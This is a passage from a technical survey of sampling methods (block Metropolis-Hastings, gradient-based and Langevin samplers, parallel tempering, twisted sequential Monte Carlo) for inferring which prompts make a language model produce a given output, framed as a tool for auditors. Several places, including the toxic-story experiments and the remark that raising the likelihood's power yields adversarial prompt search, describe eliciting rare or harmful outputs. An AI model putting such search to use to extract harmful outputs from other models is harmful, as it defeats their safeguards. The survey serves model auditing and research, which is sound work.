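A chain of one-token edits often has to pass through broken sentences to reach another good one. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* (2023) instead prompts Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following model, to edit the whole sentence, which can change several tokens and the length in one move. The sampler uses the same model to compute the probability of editing the old sentence into the new one and the probability of the reverse edit. An edit that the model is unlikely to reverse therefore has a low acceptance probability unless it greatly improves the score.

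Karan and Du make larger moves without an editor. Their program cuts the text at a random position and has a language model write the rest again. They use this to sample outputs, but it suits prompts as well, particularly if the model that rewrites the text is the prior. Suppose that the prompt keeps its length, that $c$ is the part before the cut, and that $s'$ replaces $s$ after it. The ratio of the priors is $p_0(s' \mid c)/p_0(s \mid c)$, and the ratio of the proposal probabilities is the inverse of that. They cancel, so

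$$\alpha(x' \mid x) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{p(y \mid x')}{p(y \mid x)}\right).$$

The proposals are sampled from the prior, so they are as fluent as the prior, and the acceptance step only has to compare likelihoods. But each new ending is sampled without conditioning on $y$. If only one ending in a million makes $y$ likely, a chain that has found one will reject nearly every later proposal. A reverse model that generates prompts from $y$ can make better proposals, but it requires the training that MCMC was supposed to avoid.

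Karan and Du want to sample from a base model's distribution over texts raised to a power, which favours its more probable texts. Lowering the temperature at each token would not produce this distribution. Suppose one opening word leads to a single text with probability 0.44, and another leads to two texts with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts gives the first word more weight (0.194 against 0.157), but squaring the probabilities of the opening words gives the second more weight (0.314 against 0.194). To choose the first word correctly, a sampler therefore has to account for everything that could follow it.

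Karan and Du add text in blocks and run several rounds of rewriting after each block, so that every stage starts from something plausible. Base models sampled this way nearly matched versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and did better on some tasks outside that training, such as writing code. This is good evidence that MCMC can be useful without further training, at least when ordinary generation already gives a reasonable starting point.

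*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses similar moves for text that must obey a grammar, such as computer code. Its method starts with a valid text, cuts it at a random point and regenerates everything after the cut under the grammar's rules. The acceptance step corrects the distortion caused by this constraint. An auditor whose prior allows only prompts of a certain form could use the same method.

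### Using gradients to choose the edits

A prompt of ten tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 999,990 neighbours that differ in one token. Evaluating them all for each step would be far too slow. As in a substitution search, Grathwohl and colleagues estimate all the differences from a single gradient. Treating the log-score $f(x) = \log \pi(x)$ as a smooth function of the tokens' *embeddings*, the numbers that represent them inside the model, gives the approximation

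$$f(x') - f(x) \approx \nabla f(x) \cdot (x' - x).$$

The program then proposes each neighbour with probability proportional to the exponential of half the estimated change. If it favoured improvements more strongly, it would rarely propose the reverse moves, which would lower the acceptance probability of those improvements. With exact changes and a factor of one half, $\pi(x')/\pi(x)$ and the exponentials in the two proposal probabilities cancel, leaving $r = N(x)/N(x')$, where $N(x)$ is the sum that makes the proposal probabilities at $x$ add up to 1. If neighbouring prompts have similar sums, the acceptance probability is near 1.

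Errors in the gradient estimate lead to more rejections without changing the long-run distribution. Grathwohl and colleagues prove a limit on how much efficiency the sampler can lose by using these estimates, which depends on how quickly the gradient changes. One of their examples is a weakly coupled *Ising model*, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to point the same way as their neighbours. The sampler keeps at least 0.67 of the efficiency it would have with exact differences, whatever the size of the grid. For prompts, the shortlists that Cardoso and colleagues examined suggest that gradient estimates are much less informative about the effect of swapping a word.

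Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, use the same gradient to change many positions at once. For each position $i$, they draw a new token with probability

$$q_i(x'_i \mid x) \propto \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_i f(x) \cdot (x'_i - x_i) - \frac{\lVert x'_i - x_i \rVert^2}{2\eta}\right).$$

The second term penalises large jumps, where the approximation is worst, and the step size $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. On an Ising model with 25 magnets, the sampler changed an average of six magnets per step and accepted 52% of its proposals. A version of the Grathwohl sampler that changed up to six per step accepted 43% and needed six times as much computation.

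Zhang and colleagues also tested the samplers on text, hiding a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and having each sampler fill the gaps using BERT. With the smaller of two BERT models, their sampler's sentences overlapped less with one another than those from Gibbs sampling (72.6 versus 86.8) and only slightly less with real text (21.9 versus 23.8). The greater variety is encouraging, but the correct distribution was unknown, so they could not check whether the sampler produced sentences in the right proportions. They also scored only the five most likely of every 25 sentences.

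Changing several words at once seems to help mostly at the start. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2023) found that a sampler of this type changed several words per step when it began with random text. Once sentences had formed, it proposed at most one change per step, and none in about 15% of steps. The paper therefore switches at that point to a variant that visits one position at a time and always proposes a different word. *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses the same variant for prompts because proposals that change many tokens together are often rejected.

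### Langevin dynamics on softened tokens

These discrete samplers are adaptations of *Langevin dynamics*, a method for quantities that vary continuously. If $z$ is such a quantity and $\pi(z)$ its unnormalised density, the update is

$$z' = z + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\nabla \log \pi(z) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1. The gradient pulls $z$ toward higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling at the peak. Each step needs one gradient and can change every component of $z$ at once.

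The balance between the two terms is exact only as $\eta$ shrinks to zero. If the target is a normal distribution with variance 1, the update becomes $z' = (1 - \eta/2)z + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi$, whose long-run variance is $1/(1 - \eta/4)$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the variance is 2.6% too large, and with $\eta = 1$ it is a third too large. An acceptance step would remove the error, but programs often leave it out to save time. Multiplying the variance of the noise by $T$ gives samples from $\pi^{1/T}$ instead of $\pi$ in the limit of small steps, so a program that reduces the noise toward zero gradually becomes an optimiser.

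Text has no intermediate points between one token and another. *COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), which first applied Langevin dynamics to text, creates them by giving each position a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the language model receives the average of the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities. The program updates the scores for 2,000 steps. It then converts the result to text from left to right. At each position, the language model lists its most probable tokens, and the program picks the one with the highest score.

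*Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* (Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov, 2022) describes MuCoLa, a program that runs the updates on the embeddings themselves. After every step, it moves each vector to the nearest embedding of a real token. Without this, most of the solutions it found were garbled text. Working with embeddings also takes much less memory than storing a score for every token in the vocabulary.

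Both programs reduce the noise as they run. COLD's steps require noise with a variance of 0.2, but its noise schedule ends far below that. Qin and colleagues describe this as a transition from exploration to optimisation. MuCoLa's noise decreases toward zero. Langevin dynamics with vanishing noise concentrates on the most probable texts, although Kumar and colleagues write that the process converges to a sample from the intended distribution.

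One of COLD's three tasks closely resembles prompt inversion. Given the first and last sentences of a story, the program must write the sentence between them. One term in its objective is the log-probability of the last sentence given the middle one. This is the likelihood used in prompt inversion, with the last sentence as the target output. Another term acts much like a prior, rewarding a middle sentence that follows fluently from the first.

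Even here, COLD does not sample a posterior. Its fluency term is highest when the mixture of tokens at each position matches the language model's full predicted distribution, so the term does not become an ordinary log-prior as the mixtures harden into single tokens. The objective also includes a bonus for using keywords from the ending and a score from a right-to-left language model. Human raters scored the stories for overall coherence on a five-point scale, giving COLD 2.96, an earlier gradient method 2.87, and a program that ignored the ending 2.70. In a separate comparison on 125 stories, removing the likelihood term, which is the one that matters for inversion, lowered overall coherence from 2.83 to 2.77, while removing the keyword bonus lowered it more, to 2.69.

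COLD's other tasks are less similar to prompt inference. In story rewriting, it adapts an ending to a changed beginning while altering as little as possible, so its output has to resemble a given text rather than elicit one. In keyword generation, the sentence it writes must contain the required words, whereas an auditor usually wants a prompt that elicits the target output without containing it.

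None of MuCoLa's tasks involves a fixed continuation. Its toxicity and sentiment experiments have the same general form as inversion for a class of outputs, with a classifier's score in place of the likelihood, but the classifier scores the text MuCoLa generates, not a model's reply to that text. Its keyword and translation tasks require certain words in the output. The results show that gradients can steer text toward a goal. For 10,000 harmless prompts, MuCoLa reduced from 52% to 9% the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, with a modest loss of fluency.

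### How the softened samplers miss the posterior

Softening the tokens changes the distribution that the sampler draws from. In a continuous space, the probability of a region depends on its volume as well as the height of the density there. Suppose that two prompts have the same posterior probability, but the softened density forms a narrow peak around one and an equally high plateau with ten times the volume around the other. A perfect sampler for the softened density will end up near the second prompt about ten times as often, and rounding to the nearest prompt will preserve this error. Du and colleagues add that the integral of the softened density may be infinite, in which case the chain can drift away forever.

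Rounding at every step, as in MuCoLa, causes a different error. The chance of landing on a token depends on the size and shape of the region of space closer to it than to any other token, which are unrelated to the token's probability. An acceptance step could correct for this only by computing the chance that the noise moves a vector into each region, which requires an integral over too many dimensions to be feasible.

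Without an acceptance step, the program may never compare the scores of two prompts. Zhang and colleagues give an example with two allowed points, $-1$ and $1$, and a log-score of $2\sin(\pi z/2)$. The slope is zero at both points, but the log-scores differ by 4, which makes $1$ about 55 times as probable as $-1$. A sampler that relies on gradients at the allowed points treats them as equally probable.

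Making the steps small enough to remove the error is impractical because the chain then hardly moves. For distributions whose log-probability is quadratic, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error of their sampler without an acceptance step shrinks at least as fast as $\exp(-1/(2\eta))$. For the same distributions and a closely related sampler, Du and colleagues prove that the time to converge grows at least as fast as $\exp(c/(2\eta))$, for some positive constant $c$.

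Some recent methods accept these errors because they are meant only to steer a model's output. *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing* (2025) uses discrete gradient-based sampling to adjust the model's token probabilities during generation. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, simplify the discrete Langevin proposal by keeping only its gradient term, which removes the penalty on large jumps. An auditor who needs only one working prompt can likewise ignore whether the samples appear in the right proportions, but a claim that a third of the posterior consists of questions about whodunits requires those proportions to be correct.

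### Tests against known distributions

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (Amini, Du and Cotterell, 2023) is designed to sample correctly while keeping the continuous space. It divides this space into cells, one around each token's embedding, and spreads each token's probability over its cell. The current text behaves like a particle with random momentum. When it reaches the edge of a less probable cell, it crosses if it is moving fast enough and bounces back if not. This is a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and Langevin dynamics is a one-step version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

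Amini and colleagues first tested their sampler on four points at the corners of a square, with known probabilities. They discarded 500 steps, took 200 samples and measured how far the sampled proportions were from the correct ones. The new sampler came closest, and its lead over MuCoLa (with an acceptance step added) was largest when the probabilities were very unequal. But the method relies on cells of equal size, which the corners of a square have. They could not compute the cell sizes for a real vocabulary, so they assumed the sizes were equal, acknowledging that this may be false.

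Their test on GPT-2 was less decisive. It compared the perplexity of 100 samples from each method with that of 1,000 texts GPT-2 had generated in the usual way. All the methods came fairly close, though MuCoLa favoured the most typical texts and the new sampler reproduced the unusual ones better.

Later in 2023, the same three researchers and four others (Du and colleagues) concluded that structured Voronoi sampling does not converge to the right distribution for real language models either. They gave up continuous space and instead used discrete gradient-based proposals with an acceptance step. They compared the samplers on a language with two words, small enough that they could calculate every probability. COLD's long-run distribution was far from the correct one. MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but did not match it for any, whereas the new samplers converged to it.

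GPT-2 can produce too many texts to list all their probabilities, so Du and colleagues tracked the average log-probability of the sampled text. The new samplers quickly reached the average of 2,000 texts generated normally, while MuCoLa levelled off at a different value. Matching this average is necessary but doesn't prove that a sampler is correct, because a chain confined to one topic could match it too.

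They tested whether a correct sampler would be more useful, since the earlier programs might have worked well for other reasons. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on restaurant reviews and asked for reviews of seven types of food, using a classifier for the type of food as the likelihood. *Success* in the table is the share of reviews that a separate classifier assigned to the right type of food.

| Method | Success | Perplexity |
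|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 0.12 | 5.10 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.09 |
| Structured Voronoi sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 |
| Discrete proposals, all positions at once | 0.96 | 6.82 |
| The same, then one position at a time | 0.99 | 5.17 |

The correct samplers did better on both measures, and their text was almost as fluent as GPT-2's own. The task resembles sampling prompts from a posterior, since both multiply a language-model prior by a likelihood, but it is easier. The reviews were 20 tokens long and a hint of the right cuisine was enough for the classifier, whereas there may be very few prompts that make a 50-token target output likely.

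### Moving between distant prompts

Even with a correct acceptance rule, the chain may need very many steps to reach all the likely prompts. "The quick brown fox jumps" and an instruction to repeat a phrase can both lead to "over the lazy dog", but share hardly any words. Suppose they are equally probable, and every path of one-token edits between them includes a string a billion times less probable than either. Even when the program proposes the right edit, it accepts it only once in a billion times. After a million steps, an auditor would see many variants of one prompt and none of the other. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes this as a trade-off, since MCMC can work with proposals that cover only the neighbourhood of the current text, but may then stay there.

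Qin and colleagues seem to have seen this happen when they used Mix and Match to rewrite story endings. The rewritten endings overlapped with the originals by 85%, compared with 57% for COLD, and fitted the new beginnings less well than COLD's did. The researchers suggest the chain got stuck around the original ending. But the two programs also had different objectives, which could account for part of the gap.

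*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) proves when one-token updates are fast and when they are slow. The result depends on the largest effect that changing one token can have on the prediction at another position, summed over all the other positions. If this total, $a$, is below 1 for every position, two chains that start from different texts of $n$ tokens tend to merge, because each update multiplies the expected number of differences between them by at most $1 - (1-a)/n$. For 20 tokens and $a = 0.5$, the chains agree completely with 99% probability after about 300 updates. Updates are fast at high temperatures, which weaken the influence of each word on the others, but at low temperatures the time can grow exponentially. The theorem covers masked language models, not prompt posteriors, but the words of a good prompt also depend heavily on one another, and a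 long target output adds further constraints.

*Parallel tempering* uses the fast regime to help the slow one. The program runs several chains at once, each sampling from $\pi^{1/T}$ at a different temperature $T$. At $T = 3$, the string that was a billion times less probable is only a thousand times less probable, so the chain crosses much sooner. From time to time the program proposes to swap the prompts of two chains. For temperatures $T_i$ and $T_j$ with prompts $x_i$ and $x_j$, it accepts with probability

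$$\min\!\left(1, \left[\frac{\pi(x_j)}{\pi(x_i)}\right]^{1/T_i - 1/T_j}\right).$$

If the hotter chain holds the better prompt, the swap always goes through. If the hotter chain is at $T = 3$ and its prompt scores 27 times lower than the prompt at $T = 1$, the swap goes through one time in nine. The rule preserves the correct distribution for each chain, so the samples at $T = 1$ still come from the posterior.

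Zhou and Ou apply parallel tempering to instructions for language models. They start with a few pairs of inputs and outputs, multiply the likelihoods of all the outputs by a language-model prior, and sample prompts of a fixed length. On an easy task, a single chain was enough. Given four English sentences with their translations into classical Chinese, the best of ten runs from random text found an instruction that means "Write it as a simple ancient Chinese expression." On a poetry task, a single chain stayed near the wrong line, and parallel tempering recovered the correct one. Across 24 other tasks, starting from instructions that a language model had written, the method raised average accuracy from 60.0% to 63.2%. The largest gains came where the starting instruction misdescribed the task. Accuracy sometimes fell even as the posterior score rose, because a few examples do not define a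 task well.

The program returns only the highest-scoring prompt that the chain at $T = 1$ has visited, so these experiments test how well it optimises, not whether it visits different kinds of prompt in the right proportions. Dividing the whole log-score by $T$ also weakens the prior along with the likelihood, so a hot chain can spend most of its time among strings that no one would write. An auditor could instead temper only the likelihood, raising it to powers from 0 to 1. The hottest chain, at power 0, would then sample from the prior, where the prompts are fluent and a fresh draw can replace the whole prompt in a single move.

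## Sampling token by token: twisted sequential Monte Carlo

A Markov chain starts from a complete prompt and may need many edits to reach a very different one. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead builds prompts from scratch, one token at a time. It keeps a population of partial prompts, called *particles*, and adds a token to each. It then drops the particles that seem unlikely to lead to the target output, copies those that seem likely to, and repeats.

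Sampling token by token keeps the text fluent at every step, because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it. The program can abandon a poor opening after a few tokens and use the time for better ones. The particles grow in parallel, so a 20-token prompt takes 20 rounds, however many particles there are. Their weights also give an estimate of $Z$, which Metropolis–Hastings does not provide because $Z$ cancels out of its acceptance rule.

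The hard part is judging a prompt before it is finished. A *twist function* estimates, for a partial prompt, how probable the target output will be once the prompt is complete. How well SMC works depends mostly on how good these estimates are.

### Extending, weighting and resampling

SMC extends a simpler method, *importance sampling*, which draws complete prompts from a proposal distribution $q$ and gives each the weight $p_0(x)\,p(y \mid x)/q(x)$. The average weight is an *unbiased* estimate of $Z$, meaning it is correct on average over many runs. Picking one prompt with probability proportional to its weight gives an approximate sample from the posterior. If $q$ is the prior, the weight is just the likelihood, and the estimate is the simple average that fails when working prompts are rare. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models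 via Sequential Monte Carlo*, note that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between posterior and proposal. They add that importance sampling weights a text only once it is complete, although signs that it is going wrong often appear much earlier.

SMC spreads the weight over the tokens. Write $x_{1:t}$ for the first $t$ tokens of a prompt with $n$ tokens, and $\psi_t(x_{1:t})$ for the twist, a positive number. In each round, the program extends every particle with a token from the proposal and gives it the weight

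$$w_t = \frac{p_0(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})}{q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})} \cdot \frac{\psi_t(x_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(x_{1:t-1})}.$$

The twist of the empty prompt is 1. For a finished prompt there is nothing left to estimate, so the program uses the likelihood $p(y \mid x)$ itself.

The program then *resamples* the particles. It draws a new population of the same size, with replacement, choosing each particle with probability proportional to its weight. The new population may contain several copies of a particle with a large weight and none of a particle with a small one. The program then resets the weights for the next round.

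The ratio of prior to proposal corrects for any tokens that the proposal favours more than the prior does. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this ratio alone to turn text that one model proposes into approximate samples from another. The ratio of twists measures how much the new token has improved the prospects of $y$. Multiplying the weights along one prompt cancels every twist except the likelihood at the end:

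$$w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n = \frac{p_0(x)\, p(y \mid x)}{q(x)}.$$

This is the importance weight again, so poor twists do not change the distribution that SMC approaches as the number of particles grows. They may greatly increase how many particles it needs, though, because they make the program discard openings it should keep.

To estimate $Z$, one averages the weights in each round and multiplies the averages. With $K$ particles and resampling in every round,

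$$\hat{Z} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_t^{(k)}.$$

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) shows that this estimate is unbiased for any choice of twists.

Resampling adds randomness, so many programs resample only when the weights have become very unequal. The usual measure is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum_k w^{(k)})^2 / \sum_k (w^{(k)})^2$. For ten particles, it is 10 if the weights are equal and about 1.2 if one particle has 91% of the weight and the others have 1% each. Loula and colleagues resample when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, such as a third of the number of particles. In rounds without resampling, the algorithm multiplies each particle's old weight by its new one.

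### The optimal twist

Ideally, the program would keep each opening in proportion to its posterior probability, which is the total posterior probability of all the prompts that begin with it. Summing over every possible ending gives

$$p(x_{1:t} \mid y) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x_{t+1:n}} p_0(x_{1:t})\, p_0(x_{t+1:n} \mid x_{1:t})\, p(y \mid x_{1:n}).$$

The factor $p_0(x_{1:t})$ does not depend on the ending, so it can come out of the sum. What remains in the sum is the optimal twist:

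$$\psi_t^*(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1:n}} p_0(x_{t+1:n} \mid x_{1:t})\, p(y \mid x_{1:n}).$$

This is the expected likelihood of $y$ over the prior's completions of the prompt, or equivalently the probability of getting $y$ if the prior completes the opening and the target model responds to the result. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) applies the method to models that write by filling in masked tokens. It defines its ideal twist in the same way and traces twisted SMC to Whiteley and Lee (2014).

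The optimal twist for an opening is also the average of the optimal twists one token later, weighted by the prior:

$$\psi_t^*(x_{1:t}) = \sum_{x_{t+1}} p_0(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t})\, \psi_{t+1}^*(x_{1:t+1}).$$

Working backward from the end would compute every twist exactly, but it would require visiting every prompt. The sum for the empty prompt is $Z$, so computing the optimal twists is at least as hard as computing $Z$.

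Twists can also improve the proposal. Rather than drawing tokens from the prior and discarding most of them, the program can draw them from

$$q(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1}) \propto p_0(x_t \mid x_{1:t-1})\, \psi_t(x_{1:t}).$$

Zhao and colleagues call this the *twist-induced proposal* and prove that it minimises the variance of the weights in each round. With optimal twists, every particle has weight $Z$ in the first round and 1 in later rounds. A single particle is then an exact sample from the posterior, and the product of its weights is $Z$.

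### An example with two tokens

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, each either *a* or *b*. The first is *a* with prior probability 0.9, and the second is equally likely to be *a* or *b*. All the numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.115 |
| ab | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.0045 | 0.115 |
| ba | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.641 |
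| bb | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.128 |

The optimal twist for *a* is 0.01, because both endings give that likelihood. For *b* it is 0.3, the average of 0.5 and 0.1. Then $Z = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.039$, so the posterior probability that the prompt starts with *b* is $0.03/0.039$, or about 0.77.

With 1,000 particles, the optimal twists, and the prior as the proposal, SMC draws about 900 particles that start with *a* and about 100 that start with *b*. Each *a* particle gets weight 0.01 and each *b* particle gets weight 0.3, so the average weight is 0.039. Resampling then produces about 231 copies of *a* and 769 of *b*, which matches the posterior.

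The program then adds the second token, which is *a* for half of each group and *b* for the other half. Prompts *aa* and *ab* each have weight $0.01/0.01 = 1$, *ba* has weight $0.5/0.3 \approx 1.67$, and *bb* has weight $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$. The weights average 1 across all the copies, so the estimate of $Z$ is $0.039 \times 1 = 0.039$. The roughly 385 copies of *ba* have a total weight of about 641 out of 1,000, which again matches the posterior.

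With ten particles, sampling from the prior never proposes *b* in 35% of runs ($0.9^{10}$), and no twist can recover it. The twist-induced proposal avoids this by drawing *b* as the first token 77% of the time. After *b*, it draws *a* five times in six.

### Scoring an unfinished prompt

One shortcut is to use the target model's likelihood of $y$ given the unfinished prompt as the twist. This requires no training and no sum over endings, but it measures how the model would respond if the prompt ended there, even though the prompt will continue.

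If the target output is "over the lazy dog" and the opening is "The quick brown", a model that simply continues text would almost certainly write "fox" next, so the likelihood of the target is tiny. A chat model might reply that the message seems to have been cut off. The opening is still excellent, because the prior will almost always finish it with "fox jumps". An opening can also be worse than its likelihood suggests. "Who did it" may be a good prompt for "The butler did it", but it is a poor opening if most people who type those words go on to ask who did it better.

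In the two-token example, suppose that the likelihood of $y$ is 0.02 after *a* alone and 0.002 after *b* alone. With 1,000 particles, only about 11 copies of *b* survive the first round, but their later weights are large enough (250 for *ba* and 50 for *bb*) that the totals still come out right. With ten particles, no copies of *b* survive in about 89% of runs, and the estimate of $Z$ in those runs is about 0.009. In the other runs, it averages about 0.28. The estimate is unbiased, so its mean over all runs is still 0.039, but an auditor who runs the program once will probably miss the most likely kind of prompt and underestimate $Z$ by a factor of about four.

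Checking unfinished text causes similar trouble in other tasks. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. A program that only blocked tokens as they broke the rule produced dead ends such as "mortg" and "infl", which were legal so far but had no good ending. Loula and colleagues show that such token-by-token filtering would sample correctly if it scored each partial text by its expected future score, which is the optimal twist.

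### Learning the twists

Since the optimal twists are out of reach, Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate them. Their method, *contrastive twist learning*, compares two distributions over openings: the true one, $p(x_{1:t} \mid y)$, and the one that the current twists imply, $\pi_t(x_{1:t}) \propto p_0(x_{1:t})\,\psi_t(x_{1:t})$. It minimises the KL divergence from the true distribution to the implied one at every length $t$. Each training step changes the network's parameters in the direction

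$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t} \sim p(\cdot \mid y)}\big[\nabla \log \psi_t\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:t} \sim \pi_t}\big[\nabla \log \psi_t\big].$$

The positive term raises the twists of openings that occur in the posterior, and the negative term lowers the twists of openings that are likely under the current twists. The terms cancel when the distribution given by the twists matches the posterior. In the two-token example, an untrained network with all its twists at 1 gives *b* its prior probability, 0.1. The posterior probability of *b* is 0.77, so training raises the log-twist of *b* in proportion to the difference, 0.67, and lowers that of *a* by the same amount.

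Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL divergence because it heavily penalises giving low probability to openings that the posterior contains. Underrating a good opening can permanently remove it from the population, which is worse than wasting some particles on a bad opening that was overrated.

The positive term needs samples from the posterior, which the method itself is meant to produce. Simulation can supply them for some outputs. If we draw a prompt from the prior and then a reply from the target model, the prompt is an exact sample from the posterior for that reply. A network that takes the output as an additional input can learn from millions of such pairs and then provide twists for outputs it has never seen. However, an auditor usually chooses a rare output in advance. Simulated pairs will hardly ever contain anything like it, so the network has to generalise well beyond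 its training data.

The alternative is to train on approximate samples that SMC draws with the current twists. This can be slow to start. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues wanted stories that a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Until the sampler produced one, every weight was zero and the network learned nothing. A likelihood is never exactly zero, so training on a fixed output always gives some signal, but a single prompt with an unusually high weight may dominate it. An auditor could temper the likelihood by raising it to a small power at first, then gradually increasing the power. For text under constraints, *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) adds self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own samples.

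The toxic stories also show how much learned twists can help. TinyStories-33M, a very small model of children's stories, continued "Once upon a time, there was a" for ten tokens. Drawing one sufficiently toxic story by trial and error could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the model generally found none. SMC that drew tokens from the model and used learned twists only to select among them eventually gave tight bounds on $Z$ from above and below, a sign that its samples were nearly exact. Using the twists to choose the tokens as well, through the twist-induced proposal, helped more. The bounds were then tight with orders of magnitude fewer particles, and resampling made no visible difference.

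Using twists in this way takes more computation, because the program must compute a twist for every token in the vocabulary before it can choose one. Zhao and colleagues tried adding a small network on top of the frozen language model, which takes little extra computation, and training a second transformer, which roughly doubles the time per token. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that twists that only guide resampling have limited power, while twist-induced proposals require a pass through two models for each token. The added time can be small if the language model has already done most of the computation. In *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026), a small twist network adds less than 5% to the running time of the base model.

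### Inferring earlier text from later text

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on *infilling*, which is close to prompt inference. After the same opening words, TinyStories-33M had to write 15 tokens that lead into a given passage of 10 tokens. The 15 tokens correspond to the prompt and the 10 tokens to the target output. The same model supplied both the prior and the likelihood. Zhao and colleagues note that raising the likelihood to higher and higher powers turns infilling into a search for adversarial prompts.

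The experiment compared six methods on 2,000 passages sampled from the model, so each passage came with an exact posterior sample. Four of the methods learn twists, while DPG and PPO train a text generator directly. The experiment used single draws without resampling to estimate the KL divergence between each method's sampler and the posterior in both directions. The divergence from posterior to sampler is large if the sampler gives too little probability to text that is likely under the posterior. The reverse divergence is large if the sampler produces text that is very unlikely under the posterior.

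| Method | How it learns | From posterior to sampler | From sampler to posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPG | Imitates exact posterior samples | 4.90 | 13.27 |
| SIXO twists | Tell posterior samples from prior samples | 7.43 | 20.34 |
| Contrastive twists | Compare posterior samples with those the twists favour | 8.87 | 23.93 |
| PPO | Rewards the generator's own samples | 14.07 | 19.37 |
| RL twists | Enforce the recursion between successive twists | 14.96 | 31.35 |
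| FUDGE twists | Predict the outcome from the model's own completions | 19.85 | 60.93 |

DPG did best in both directions. At its divergence of 4.90, a typical posterior sample is about 130 times ($e^{4.9}$) less probable under the generator than under the posterior. For the contrastive twists, the factor is about 7,000. The number of draws needed for importance sampling grows exponentially with this divergence, so a few hundred may be enough for DPG and several thousand for the contrastive twists. With 500 draws from DPG, the bounds on $Z$ were indeed fairly tight.

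The examples are consistent with the numbers. One passage, whose heroine was called Mia, began "others and make them feel safe". The text DPG generated to precede it ended with "Mia loved to help", which is grammatical and on topic. SIXO's text ended with "She always helped her" and the contrastive method's with "Mia liked to", neither of which continues grammatically into "others".

In the experiment most like prompt inference, a trained generator beat every kind of twist. The comparison was slightly unfair to contrastive learning, which needs several negative samples for each passage. To keep memory use equal, it trained on 25 passages at a time, compared with 100 for the other methods. The experiment also suited DPG best, because exact posterior samples were plentiful. When Zhao and colleagues trained on approximate samples instead, for 20-token toxic stories, contrastive twists were about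 as good as DPG (a divergence from posterior to sampler of 1.07, against 1.12) and better than PPO (1.32). On short negative product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, contrastive twists had the lowest divergence in both directions. An auditor with a rare target output also has few or no exact samples. The two approaches can be combined by using a trained generator as the proposal for SMC.

Length made the task much harder. When the model had to write only two tokens before a single given token, the contrastive method's divergence from posterior to sampler was 0.25 instead of 8.87, and DPG's was 0.14. Real prompts and outputs are often far longer than 15 and 10 tokens. The passages were also typical of what the model writes, while auditors are often interested in atypical outputs. The infilling results make it plausible that SMC can infer prompts, but they don't justify expecting the same accuracy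 for a rare 50-token reply from a large chat model.

### Twists without training

SMC does not always need learned twists. Lew and colleagues let users write a short program that describes the text they want, and SMC then samples from the corresponding posterior. In one example, the program fills several gaps in a sentence that starts "To tell the truth, every". It fills each gap with a random number of tokens from the language model, then weights the result by the probability of the next known words. SMC can drop the lowest-weight particles after each gap, so the known words in the middle of the sentence guide the sampling as a twist would.

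Prompt inference has only one gap, which comes before all the known text. The program would generate a whole prompt, weight it by the likelihood of $y$, and then stop, which is importance sampling from the prior. Lew and colleagues mention an earlier programming library by one of them, Tan Zhi-Xuan, with an example that infers which of a set of questions probably led to an observed answer. When the list of questions is short, weighting complete prompts is enough.

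Lew and colleagues also illustrate why a sampler can be preferable to an optimiser. When they searched hard for the most probable sentence starting with "The Fed says", under the same limit on word length, they got the completion "no". The model gives this completion a probability of only about 8 in a million. It ranks first because the much greater total probability of longer sentences is divided among a vast number of them. The MAP prompt can be unrepresentatively short for the same reason. Extra computation makes a search better at finding such unrepresentative outputs, but it brings SMC closer to the posterior.

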